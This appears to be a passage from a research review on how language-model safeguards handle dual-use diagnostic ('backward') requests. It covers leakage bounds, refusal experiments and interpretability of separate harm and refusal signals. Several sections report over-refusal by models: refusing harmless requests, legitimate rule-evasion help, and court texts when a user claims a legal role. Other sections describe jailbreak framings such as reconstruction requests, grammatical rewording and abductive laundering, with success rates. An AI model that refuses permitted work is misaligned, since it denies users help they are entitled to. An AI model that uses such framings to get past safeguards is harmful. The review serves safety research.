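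Issa and colleagues propose maximal leakage, which bounds how much replies can multiply the asker's chance of guessing correctly, whatever the asker is trying to guess. It suits a provider who doesn't know what the asker wants to learn. But the measure still averages over replies, and Issa and colleagues assume a designer who will tolerate a full disclosure if it is rare enough.

Expected leakage deliberately differs from mutual information by counting only withheld conclusions. Glukhov and colleagues accept an answer that makes the asker certain of a permitted conclusion, even a false one. A baker who withheld only the truth about the butter could therefore stay within the limit by falsely blaming the eggs. Any provider using the limit would need a separate rule that answers be true.

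### The trade-off between safety and usefulness

Returning empty replies reduces the model's usefulness to honest users as much as to anyone else. If they get a real answer 3.6% of the time, the model is 3.6% as useful to them on those questions. Glukhov and colleagues also prove a more general result that covers every safeguard meeting the limit.

Let U be what an honest user wants to know, A what a malicious asker wants to know, and Y the model's answer. Let I denote mutual information, and let H(U | A) be the uncertainty about U that remains once someone knows A. The proof has three steps.

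1. What the answer tells about U is at most what it tells about A, plus what it would tell about U to someone who already knew A. In symbols, I(U; Y) ≤ I(A; Y) + I(U; Y | A).
2. An answer can't remove more uncertainty than there is, so the last term is at most H(U | A).
3. What the answer tells about A divides into a part about withheld conclusions, which the safeguard keeps to ε or less, and a part about permitted ones.

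Putting these together gives

$$I(U;Y) \;\le\; \varepsilon + H(U \mid A) + I_{\text{permitted}}(A;Y).$$

This holds for every malicious question and every starting belief in the provider's range, so the ceiling is the smallest value the right-hand side takes across them.

The ceiling is lower when the two people's interests coincide more closely. If an honest customer and a rival baker both want to know which ingredient was at fault, and the provider withholds all four possible answers, the last two terms are zero. The customer can then learn at most 0.05 of the 1.39 nats they need. If the customer only wants to know whether the shop has another cake, the ceiling is high enough for a full answer, because which ingredient was at fault is irrelevant to that question.

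Diagnosis often lies between these cases. Suppose the provider withholds which ingredients can spoil a cake, and the honest user wants to know which one spoiled this cake. Someone who knows that all four can do it may still have no idea which one did, so H(U | A) is the full 1.39 nats and the ceiling permits a complete diagnosis. That is fairly encouraging for doctors and accident investigators choosing among well-known causes. But the ceiling is only an upper bound. If some asker in the range didn't know that butter can spoil a cake, "it was the butter" would teach them that, and the limit on leakage might forbid the answer.

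The result also rests on substantial assumptions. It equates usefulness with information gained about a question, which fits a diagnosis much better than a translation or a poem. The proof treats both people's beliefs and the model's replies as one joint probability distribution, but a single distribution might not describe people who disagree about how much to trust the model. And it assumes that a safeguard meeting the limit exists, without giving a practical way to build a good one.

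Later work supports the idea of a trade-off but suggests it varies a great deal. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) model a defender and an attacker with directly opposed aims, and an AI that can't tell them apart and so gives both the same advice. They prove that if the advice always lets the defender work out their best strategy, it always lets the attacker work out theirs too. In almost all games of this kind, anyone who has the defender's best strategy can find the attacker's by solving linear equations. The proof assumes that the attacker is at least as good at computation as the defender.

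Complete help is a very demanding standard, but Mattsson and colleagues also give an example where partial help works. Four situations are equally likely. Knowing the situation lets the defender win in two of them and the attacker win in the other two. If the AI announces the situation every time, each side wins half the time, which is no better than if it had said nothing. If it announces only the two that favour the defender, the defender's expected score rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The example assumes that the AI knows the true situation and that both players trust it and start with the same beliefs, which are strong assumptions for a chatbot and its users.

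Measurements also suggest that staying safe can make answers only slightly less useful. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) compared benign and dual-use versions of the same tasks. When a model answered both versions safely, its usefulness score was only 0.04 lower on the dual-use version. For scale, the best model averaged 0.56 over all versions. The comparison excludes cases where either answer was unsafe, which may well be the harder ones.

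### What a provider would have to know

To apply the limit, a provider must decide which starting beliefs to guard against. Privacy research gives reason to doubt that any choice would be satisfactory. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) describes a 2006 proof by Cynthia Dwork that no useful release of data can prevent disclosure to people with arbitrary background knowledge. Dwork and Moni Naor illustrate this with a parable, which *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination* (2018) repeats. Someone knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That person can work out her exact height from a table of average heights, but other readers learn nothing about her from it.

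A provider that guards against every belief an asker might hold can say almost nothing useful, but if it assumes a typical asker, the guarantee fails for the others. Steinke and Ullman (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy*, warn that such assumptions can also fail later. For example, an employer who learns that two employees have expensive medical conditions can't identify them at first, but can once the healthy employees volunteer that they are well, and by then nobody can take back the first disclosure.

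Privacy researchers partly avoided this problem by settling for a weaker guarantee. Differential privacy limits how much more a release can reveal when one person's record is included in the data. It doesn't limit what anyone could have inferred without that record. An equivalent for general knowledge is hard to see, since a fact like "bad butter spoils cakes" isn't in any person's record.

The provider must also list the conclusions it wants to withhold. This is easy for a multiple-choice question with one marked answer, but a free-text answer can express the same conclusion in endless ways. *LLM Censorship* (2023), a forerunner of the leakage proposal, argued that judging outputs by their meaning can be undecidable, so no program could get every case right. The list will also omit some dangerous conclusions because the provider has not thought of them.

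*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* notes that when a database declines a query, the denial itself releases information. The empty-reply method misses this leakage because it assumes that silence tells the asker nothing. Suppose the baker truthfully clears any innocent ingredient but declines to discuss the guilty one. A customer who has heard that the eggs were fine has a confidence of 1/3 that the butter is guilty. If the baker then declines to discuss the butter, that confidence rises to 1, so a reply with no content has leaked 1.10 nats. The baker could avoid this by deciding whether to decline based only on the question and the earlier answers, never on the truth.

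The formula's most serious flaw for judging misuse is that it measures confidence rather than ability. Someone can be certain of a cause they can't reproduce, as with the lamp's surge, and the formula would still count that certainty in full. An answer might also supply the temperature or timing someone lacked without changing their beliefs about the cause. The formula would miss that help unless the provider had listed the detail as a separate withheld conclusion.

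The tradition Soares and colleagues work in partly addresses this by scoring an answer with a "gain function" that describes the adversary's goals and capabilities. A correct first guess helps someone who can try only one ingredient, but the diagnosis is of little use to someone who can replace all four. The provider would still have to know which kind of person was asking.

In practice, people tend to judge answers more roughly. OpenAI's safe-completion training also scores the answer, but without calculating anyone's beliefs. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of models used for finding information, includes a grading rule that fails a response if a harmful actor is "measurably closer to their goal" after reading it. This rule still compares the actor before and after the answer, but by what they can do rather than what they believe. A grader who has only the text must estimate that difference,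 though researchers can observe it in a controlled trial of uplift.

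## Behavioural experiments: whether refusals hold when the form of a question changes

If an explanation can reveal as much as a plan, a model that refuses to plan but will explain may have a gap in its safeguards. Experiments can test whether models behave this way. Researchers have often changed the form of a request and measured how models respond, but they have rarely changed only the direction of inference.

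### The comparison that would answer the question

A good test would pair each forward request with a backward request that needs the same information, and keep the subject, length, tone and level of detail as similar as possible. Graders would then judge each answer by the information it contains, because a model can say no and then help anyway, or agree to help and provide nothing useful.

The test would also need harmless pairs, such as the two questions about the collapsed loaf. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful forward requests and 40% of the matching backward ones, a gap of 50 points. Suppose it also refuses 30% of harmless forward requests that sound alarming, and 10% of the matching backward ones. Its refusal rate is then 20 points lower for backward questions even when they are harmless, so only 30 of the 50 points are specific to harm.

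Automated judges are a common source of error. Most researchers have another language model grade the answers because reading thousands of them is slow. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that adding a refusal phrase to the start of a harmful answer could make any of the seven judges it reports on classify the answer as harmless. WildGuard, a widely used judge, was trained on data containing no harmful answers that open with a refusal. Searching for phrases like "Sorry, I cannot" is even cruder because it counts every answer without such a phrase as compliance. If answers that mix refusal with harmful content are more common for one kind of question than another, the judge can create a false difference in refusal rates or hide a real one.

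Studies also differ in how many tries they give a model. A model that fails on one try in ten will fail at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time, if the tries are independent, so failure rates aren't comparable between studies that allow different numbers of tries. Commercial models can also change without notice, and some refusals may come from a filter separate from the model.

### Direct tests of backward requests

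Three papers come close to testing backward requests. In a July 2026 experiment with 50 requests, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 58% of requests for a reconstruction and 0% of direct requests, and GPT-4o-mini to 52% and 4%. GPT-5-family models refused every reconstruction in the main test, but not under every condition. *Harmful Prompt Laundering* (Joo, Koh and Jung, 2025) reported success rates of over 95% on GPT-series models and 70% across all the models tested, using abductive framing together with a second technique. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) found that 15 models all avoided fulfilling a harmful aim when a short input stated it outright, but avoided it only 52 to 60% of the time, on average, when they had to infer it.

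These effects are large, but none of the papers isolates the effect of direction. With 50 requests, the true rate for GPT-4o could plausibly be from 44 to 71%, and a model that failed on none of them could still have a true failure rate of up to about 7%. Joo and colleagues' headline rates also include the second technique, so they can't show how much of the effect came from abduction. The study by Fu and colleagues concerns what the user wants rather than what caused an outcome, but it has a useful control with harmless aims. GPT-oss-20b worked these out correctly in 95 to 100% of cases, so a failure to understand the input is unlikely to explain why it so often went along with harmful ones.

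### The same request in eight grammatical forms

In 2024 researchers found that refusals did not carry over from one grammatical form to another until the training data included both forms, but their experiment changed two grammatical features at once. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) tested the two features separately and found that each had an effect.

Their study comes closest to the ideal design. They took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that look similar, all phrased as commands, and had a language model rewrite each in seven other forms without changing its meaning. In the loaf example, "Tell me how to make a loaf collapse" might become "How does someone make a loaf collapse?" They put the harmful requests to 16 open models ten times each and counted a failure if any of the ten answers was harmful.

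Every model failed more often on at least one other form than on commands. Failure rates were 15 to 71 percentage points higher on a model's weakest form than on commands. Larger models weren't reliably better, and in three of the eight model families the larger one had the wider gap. These gaps are worst cases because they use each model's weakest form, so a typical rewording would increase failures by less.

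WildGuard graded the answers. When Klerings and colleagues checked 120 of its decisions by hand, they disagreed with ten, and in nine of those WildGuard had recorded a refusal where they saw compliance. The true failure rates are therefore probably somewhat higher than the reported ones. The check doesn't show whether the errors were more common for one form of question than another.

The harmless requests show that models were not simply refusing commands. In Gemma-2 2B, the small model they examined most closely, the two forms that drew the most refusals of harmful requests also drew the most refusals of harmless lookalikes, at 25 and 30%, compared with 8 to 17% for the other six. But when the researchers gave three other models everyday requests phrased as commands, the models refused at most 1% of them. A command seems to push a model towards refusal only when the subject is already suspect.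 (Probes of the models' internal states suggest that they recognise the harm about equally well in every form.)

Klerings and colleagues trace the gap to training data. Commands made up 59 to 87% of the English prompts in the data for three open model families, depending on the family and the stage of training. To test whether this mattered, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the examples that teach refusal. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that produced at least one harmful answer in ten tries.

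| Form of the test request | No refusal examples | Refusal examples all commands | Refusal examples in mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Statement | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| Six other forms | 68–90 | 38–85 | 8–13 |

Varied examples nearly closed the gap, with little effect on general ability. They also made the model worse at refusing commands, probably because it saw fewer refused commands while the rest of its training still trained it to obey them. The explanation isn't quite complete, because two of the three families still had the gap even though their safety data already had a more even mix of forms. Klerings and colleagues attribute this to the commands in the rest of the data.

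All eight forms ask how to do something, so none is a backward request. The study shows that refusal can fail when only the grammar of a request changes. Refusal could plausibly also fail when only the direction changes, but nobody has yet run the same training experiment on direction.

### Refusals that spread to harmless topics

Refusal training can also cause over-refusal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call the harmless parts of a harmful request "refusal triggers". A model trained to refuse a request for help making a fraudulent video may also learn to refuse requests for help with an ordinary video.

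Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harm from a set of harmful training requests while keeping everything else, and checked that GPT-4o would answer the harmless versions. They then trained small models to refuse the original requests. One of these models, a version of Llama 3 previously modified to refuse very little, refused 3.6% of the harmless versions before training and 71.4% afterwards, even though the training also included ordinary requests with helpful answers. When they trained it on refusals alone, it refused all the harmless versions.

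They next rewrote the harmless remainders at three distances from the original. Changing the words while keeping every object and action left refusals almost unchanged at 70.6%. Allowing one element to drop out lowered the rate to 64.3%, and allowing any number to drop out lowered it to 45.4%. The model was apparently responding to the things and actions a request mentioned rather than to particular words.

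This result is compatible with the large effect of grammar, though the two seem to conflict. In the example Xue and colleagues print, every rewrite is still a command. Swapping words may have little effect on a model that is quite sensitive to whether a request is phrased as a command.

In the student security contest, Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 30.5% of prompts containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. They describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning. But these were real prompts about whatever the students were doing, not matched pairs, so part of the difference may arise because such terms are more common in the kinds of task that models refuse anyway.

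Triggers also suggest a remedy: training the model to answer the harmless remainders. Xue and colleagues compared training on 248 such requests with training on about 22,000 general-purpose ones. After safety training with the general-purpose set, the Llama model refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems. The smaller set reduced this to 1.0%, but compliance with harmful requests on one test rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. The direction of these results is more informative than their size, because the study scored answers by keywords and a model that refuses most school mathematics problems is far from anything a company would release.

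Triggers would lead a model to refuse more backward requests, whereas a gap would let more of them through. A doctor asking what poisoned a patient mentions many of the same substances as a poisoner, so a model that refuses whenever those substances are mentioned would probably refuse the doctor too.

### Does the model consider what its answer would do?

A sensible safeguard would depend more on the consequences of answering than on the topic. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) provides the most recent evidence, from August 2026. Jordan collected requests from public tests that six commercial models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, sometimes refused and sometimes answered. This stage included no plainly harmful requests. Most of the refused requests asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message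 to send.

In 265 cases, a language model rewrote the request to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The tested models then answered 263 of the 265 on all four tries. Based on their earlier behaviour, they would have answered about 29 on all four tries if the rewriting had made no difference. Two judges from other companies had to agree before an answer counted as compliance, so grading errors are unlikely to explain such a large change.

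This suggests that the form of a question can matter because it changes what the answer provides. Someone diagnosing a fault usually wants an explanation, and a model that gives one while withholding a finished procedure may be behaving well. But the judges recorded only whether a model answered, not how useful the answer was, and an explanation can still contain the if-then statement a planner needs. Jordan also notes that the experiment lacks a paraphrase control, in which the wording changes but the request is still for something usable, so rewording alone might account for part of the effect.

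Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, tested directly whether models' refusals depend on outcomes. Each request in their benchmark combines a background sentence that sounds innocent or alarming with a question whose answer is safe or dangerous. Each of the 150 cases, drawn from 15 topics, appears in all four versions, for a total of 600 requests. The versions in which the two parts conflict are the revealing ones, because a model whose refusals depended only on outcomes would answer the safe question despite an alarming background and refuse the dangerous question despite an innocent one.

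None of the 12 open models came close to both answering the safe questions and refusing the dangerous ones. Llama-3-8B refused 65% of the safe questions with alarming backgrounds and answered 18% of the dangerous questions with innocent ones. A small Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning refused only 5% of the safe questions but answered 78% of the dangerous ones. The models differed mostly in which mistake they made more often. Wu and colleagues call the underlying problem consequence-blindness.

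They then built a training set of 4,000 requests, each paired with a response that reasons about consequences before answering. For comparison, they trained the same models on responses with general safety reasoning and on responses with no reasoning. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on the conflicting requests:

| Training | Dangerous questions answered (%) | Safe questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
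| None | 60.6 | 26.0 |
| Safe responses, no reasoning | 14.8 | 68.8 |
| General safety reasoning | 19.5 | 55.0 |
| Reasoning about consequences | 16.7 | 53.2 |

Training on consequences cut dangerous answers by nearly three-quarters but doubled needless refusals. It did two or three points better than general safety reasoning on both measures, so most of the improvement came from safety training in general. Reasoning of either kind made refusals more selective. On a separate test of harmless requests containing alarming words, the trained Qwen model answered slightly more often than before and the trained Mistral model slightly less often, so the results only partly support the paper's claim to reduce over-refusal.

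Wu and colleagues also count it as a mistake to refuse a safe question because of what the background sentence can reveal about the user's intent, which is debatable. A pharmacist who has just heard a customer threaten someone might reasonably decline to discuss even mild medicines. Some of the refusals counted as blindness to consequences could therefore be responses to the user's intent.

### When users give their reasons

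If models refuse based on a judgement about intent, they should refuse less often when the user has an honest and respectable reason. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) studied requests for help evading rules that the user has no duty to obey. This may be because the body that made the rule has no authority, the rule is unjust or absurd, someone is applying it unfairly, or the user has a compelling reason for an exception. One example is a housing policy that discriminates against families.

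A language model wrote 1,290 such requests, including a control group about fair and legitimate rules, and automated checks removed any case whose injustice was open to argument. Pattison and colleagues tested 18 model configurations from seven families on the requests. Another model sorted the answers, and two human reviewers agreed closely with it about which ones helped.

The models declined 75.4% of requests to evade a defeated rule. This figure includes replies that offered sympathy or general information but left the user unable to do what they had asked. An automated check found that over half of the cases called for knowledge that could be harmful in itself, which explains some of the refusals. The models still declined 59.6% of requests in the remaining cases.

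The models were somewhat sensitive to the reasons. They helped with 24.6% of requests about defeated rules and 4.2% of those about legitimate ones, and the difference grew to 33 points where the knowledge was safe. In 57.5% of the defeated-rule cases the model discussed whether the rule deserved obedience, and more than half of the refusals included such a discussion, though engaging with a reason doesn't mean accepting it. The findings about engagement are less certain because human reviewers agreed only moderately with the automated judge about what counted, and the judge tended to count responses as engagement when the reviewers did not.

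Models that helped more often overall were not necessarily better at distinguishing defeated rules from legitimate ones. Grok-4 helped with 58.0% of requests about defeated rules, the highest rate, but also with 33.5% of requests about legitimate ones. The GPT-5.4 models helped with at most 10.8% of requests about defeated rules.

Some caution is justified here, because the model can't check the user's story and anyone can describe a fair rule as unjust. It is harder to justify refusing more often when a user merely states a profession. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, with and without a sentence identifying the user as a lawyer or as counsel to a supreme court. Three refused significantly more often with the sentence, and the fourth hardly ever refused.

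They then asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real Swiss criminal judgments. In English, Llama 3.1 8B refused 18.8% of the paragraphs without the court role and 69.0% with it, although refusing protected no one because the user already had the text. Apertus, a Swiss model, also refused more with the role, mainly in French. The other two models refused almost none of the paragraphs either way.

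Campbell and colleagues saw the same thing in security work, where models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that did not. When they rewrote prompts to remove the claim, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. They suggest that models have learned to distrust such claims because people often make false ones to get around safeguards.

### Surface form or a guess about intent

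A model's greater willingness to answer backward requests has two possible explanations. Its refusals may depend on surface features that happened to accompany harmful requests in training, which backward requests lack. That would be a defect in the safeguard. Alternatively, its refusals may depend on an estimate of the user's likely intent, with the reasonable assumption that people who ask what caused an outcome are mostly investigators, students and the curious. In that case, the safeguard might be working roughly as it should.

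The effect of grammar is the clearest evidence for the first reading. Turning a command into a question reveals almost nothing about a person's purpose, yet it changed the outcome for all 16 models, and changing the grammar of the training examples changed it again. Even a charitable guess about intent wouldn't justify the answers, since the judge counted only those with harmful content. The court paragraphs also support this reading, at least for Llama.

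Evidence for the second reading comes mostly from larger and newer models. They helped more with breaking unjust rules than just ones, and they gave explanations when they would not reliably give instructions. But neither result quite shows that the models were judging intent. In Jordan's experiment, the kind of answer requested changed, but the purpose behind the request need not have. Pattison and colleagues found models reluctant to help break rules even when the user's purpose was plain and defensible. These models seem to respond largely to the type of help requested, which is better than responding to grammar but does not require much insight into the person asking.

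The readings also overlap, because a model can only infer intent from the text, and some features of the wording are better evidence than others. Grammatical form is very poor evidence. A stated profession is weak evidence because anyone can claim one, though it's odd to count it against the user. The level of practical detail the user wants is much better evidence. A model would therefore be failing if it answered a backward request simply because it wasn't a command, but not if it answered because the request called for a diagnosis without a working procedure.

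### Older and newer models

In the July 2026 results, GPT-4o failed on most reconstructions, while the GPT-5 family refused all of them in the main test. Fu and colleagues also found that a newer OpenAI model did better. When the aim had to be inferred from a short input, GPT-4.1 avoided fulfilling it in about 24% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 85%. Google's models did not improve in the same way. Gemini 3 Flash avoided fulfilling the aim in 27% of cases on short inputs, compared with 8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but on the longest inputs it did so in only 6%, compared with 22% for the older model.

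So the gap is not inevitable in language models, and results for GPT-4o are a poor guide to its successors. But newer models in general have not closed it. OpenAI's models changed in several ways between these generations, including the company's move from classifying requests to scoring answers, so the comparison can't show which change helped.

Longer reasoning is one possible explanation. Fu and colleagues varied how much an open model, GPT-oss-120b, reasoned before answering, and the share of safe responses rose from 27.0% at the lowest setting to 80.4% at the highest. New training can't explain the rise, because the model was the same throughout. But training a model to reason is not enough. Wu and colleagues report that reasoning versions of models did worse on their benchmark than ordinary versions, mainly because they refused too many safe questions. Their figures support that explanation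 for only one of the three most closely matched pairs. In the other two, the reasoning versions refused fewer safe questions and answered more dangerous ones, perhaps because the extra training had weakened their refusals.

Another possible explanation is that OpenAI trained its newer models on requests for reconstruction, much as the 2024 researchers closed their gap by adding the missing grammatical form. The GPT-5 family's lapses under other conditions make this a little more likely, since a model that had learned the general principle should have refused more consistently. To help distinguish the two explanations, developers could train a model to refuse several kinds of harmful backward request, leave one kind out, and test whether it refuses that kind too while still answering the harmless versions.

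## Experiments inside models: harm, refusal and the direction of recall

When a model gives a harmful answer to a backward request, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised it and answered anyway. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates can't separate these two faults, which need different remedies. A model that misses the harm needs more or better safety data, but if it recognises the harm, the developer has to repair the link between recognising harm and refusing. Researchers can look for the difference in open models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect.

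### Reading a concept as a direction

A model splits text into fragments called tokens and passes them through a series of layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, a list of usually a few thousand numbers. A list of two numbers defines a point on paper, and a longer list defines a point in a space with more dimensions. A direction in this space is unrelated to the direction of inference.

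To find the direction for a concept, researchers run the model on prompts that involve the concept and on prompts that don't. They average the activations of each set at one layer and one token position, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length one:

$$v = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}} \rVert}$$

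Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and that questions about bread averaged (3, 1) while questions about the weather averaged (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), which scaled to length 1 gives the bread direction, (1, 0). A new question with the activation (2.5, 4) scores 2.5 along that direction, which is closer to the bread questions' average of 3 than to the weather questions' average of 1. To compare two directions, researchers use the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

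A direction found this way might only correlate with the concept. If the bread questions were all shorter than the weather questions, the "bread" direction might track length instead. Researchers therefore test it causally by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model processes a question about the weather. If the model starts discussing bread, the direction does affect its behaviour. Not every study has this causal evidence. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* reports only behaviour, mainly because only correlations supported its internal measurement.

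### Separate signals for harm and refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identified a direction for refusal, which researchers then often assumed also represented harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on chat versions of Llama2, Llama3 and Qwen2.

They compared activations at two positions, the last token of the user's message and the last token of the whole input, which comes slightly later because chat software adds markers to show that the user has finished. At both positions the model has read the complete request, so any difference between them reflects what it does with the request afterwards.

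When a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, harm and refusal are either both present or both absent, so these requests can't be used to tell the two apart. Zhao and colleagues used them only to define two reference clusters. They then checked which cluster each kind of mistake resembled, answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one.

| Kind of mistake | At the end of the user's message, resembles | At the end of the whole input, resembles |
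|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | Harmful requests, refused | Harmless requests, answered |
| Harmless request, refused | Harmless requests, answered | Harmful requests, refused |

Activations at the earlier position grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the later position grouped by how the model responded. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports a check of neighbouring tokens, in which the last token of the message was the only one where both kinds of mistake grouped by harm in all the models.

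The pattern at the later position could also have arisen if the model's assessment of harm changed between the two positions and the model then acted on the new, mistaken assessment. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues extracted a harm direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one. Adding either to a harmless request could make the model refuse it, so refusals alone couldn't show that the two directions do different things.

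Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking the model to say "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. This reverses the usual pattern, since a harmful request now calls for a word of agreement and a harmless one for a word of refusal. Their conference slides give the example of a request about making a cake. The model answered "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

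Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. The cake example can't quite establish this, because a direction that only made the word "No" more likely would have had the same result. The slides also include a plainly harmful request, for which adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction seems to make refusing words more likely even where they would mean that the request is safe. This effect is a rather shallow kind of refusal and clearly differs from that of the harm direction.

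The slides give a cosine of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama2. The smallest Llama2 model has 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero. The overlap is therefore slight but probably not due to chance.

The harm signal was also the more robust of the two, and retraining a model to accept harmful requests barely changed it. Zhao and colleagues used it to build a detector called Latent Guard, which they compared with Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. On harmful requests reworded to be persuasive, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. This was one of Latent Guard's best results, and the two detectors performed more similarly on other kinds of request.

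Later work mostly supports the separation. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a cosine of 0.16 in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model family, and a harm direction that separated harmful requests from matched harmless ones by about five standard deviations. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that harm also remained easier to read than refusal in multi-turn conversations.

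Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) worked with 11 refusal directions, which led to different styles of refusal, such as claiming to be unable to help. The separation between the harm and refusal directions also varies by layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B were most similar around layer 12 and became less similar in the late layers.

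### What this predicts for backward requests

If harm and refusal are separate signals, a backward request could activate the harm signal without the refusal signal. If most requests that a model is trained to refuse are how-to questions, the refusal signal might depend partly on features of those questions and weaken when they are missing, while the harm signal persists. This is only a prediction, because none of the studies in this section measured either signal on backward requests.

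Studies that vary grammar make this plausible. Klerings and colleagues found that models registered harm about equally well in all eight grammatical forms tested, although refusals varied widely. In *Question, Then Affirm*, Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) found that changing only the form shifted the internal state linked to refusal in one open model. Restoring that state brought refusal back in 12 of 13 selected cases.

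The harm signal itself is probably also weaker for backward requests. Zhao and colleagues read it at the end of the user's message, before the model answers. A harmful forward request usually states what the user wants to bring about, whereas a backward request describes something that has already happened, and any dangerous information may appear only in the answer. The message would then contain little harmful content for the model to detect at the point where the signal is read.

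The opposite worry is that the harm signal might follow the subject too closely. As *Mark, Don't Erase* found, models can represent ordinary virology questions much as they represent hazardous ones. If backward requests behave similarly, a physician's question about a poisoned patient could produce a strong harm signal, and the model would be right to answer it anyway. A study could tell these cases apart by measuring both signals on matched requests and judging separately whether a full answer would be dangerous:

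| Harm signal | Refusal signal | If the answer would be dangerous | If the answer would be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Weak | Harm registered but not acted on | Useful answer on an alarming subject |
| Weak | Weak | Harm missed | Useful answer |
| Strong | Strong | Correct refusal | Over-refusal from misjudged harm |
| Weak | Strong | Correct refusal, for some other reason | Over-refusal despite a correct judgement |

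*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harm directions varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did. A harm direction taken from a general set of requests might therefore measure harmfulness poorly in a category such as toxicology, and a weak signal there could be due to the measurement.

### Training the two signals to appear together

In July 2026 Chua and colleagues published HARC ("harmfulness and refusal coupling"), a training method meant to close the gap between a model's harm and refusal signals. They first examined three kinds of disguised harmful request in Llama-3.1-8B. One kind weakened the refusal signal and left the harm signal intact, another did the reverse, and the third weakened both. A model can therefore fail because it doesn't detect the harm, or because it detects the harm but doesn't refuse.

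They also looked at activations during the first 32 tokens of the model's answer. For two of the three disguises, a strong harm signal appeared there, even in some cases where it had been absent when the model read the request. For the third, the signal was present but weaker. A model can therefore first register harm while writing its answer, by which point it has usually committed to answering.

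HARC trains on both stages. For a harmful request, let p stand for the cosine between the model's activation and one of the two directions. Training penalises the model by

$$L = \max(0,\; m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\; m - p_{\text{refusal}})$$

where m is a chosen threshold. The penalty disappears once both signals exceed m. For a harmless request the penalty is

$$L = \max(0,\; p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\; p_{\text{refusal}}),$$

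which disappears when neither signal is positive. The same penalties apply to the activations in the answer. Two further terms train the model to produce a refusal on harmful requests and keep its answers to harmless ones close to those of the original model. Because training gradually changes the activations, HARC recalculates the directions every 200 steps.

The formula rewards the model for having both signals on harmful examples and neither on harmless ones. It doesn't make one signal trigger the other, and Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling is indirect. After training, though, the two directions were much more similar in the trained layers and later ones.

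The table compares HARC with ordinary refusal training on the same requests. All figures are percentages. The rate of harmful answers is an average over four kinds of disguised request. XSTest and CoCoNot are public tests of over-refusal.

| Model and training | Harmful answers | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0 | 10.9 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal examples only | 15.7 | 23.9 | 27.5 |
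| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 9.2 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 63.2 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, refusal examples only | 25.7 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, HARC | 13.3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |

These results are impressive, since safety training usually reduces harmful answers but increases needless refusals. Chua and colleagues argue that using the same data isolates the effect of the coupling, but it doesn't fully do so, because only HARC has the term that preserves harmless answers. That term could account for much of the difference in over-refusal.

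HARC can only strengthen an existing harm signal. It helped least against the disguise that had weakened both signals, where harmful answers fell only from 35% to 29% on Llama and from 42% to 34% on Qwen. Retraining the model on about 160 harmful examples was also enough to undo it. This matters much more for models whose weights are public than for those that users can reach only through a company's servers.

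Chua and colleagues did not test backward requests. If their results carry over, the part of the method that acts on the answer seems more promising, because it could interrupt a diagnosis that turned into usable instructions even when the question had looked innocent. It would help little if the harm signal stayed weak throughout the answer. It might also interrupt the toxicologist, since a legitimate diagnosis can contain the same sentences. XSTest doesn't measure this risk, because most of its harmless requests sound alarming but have plainly safe answers.

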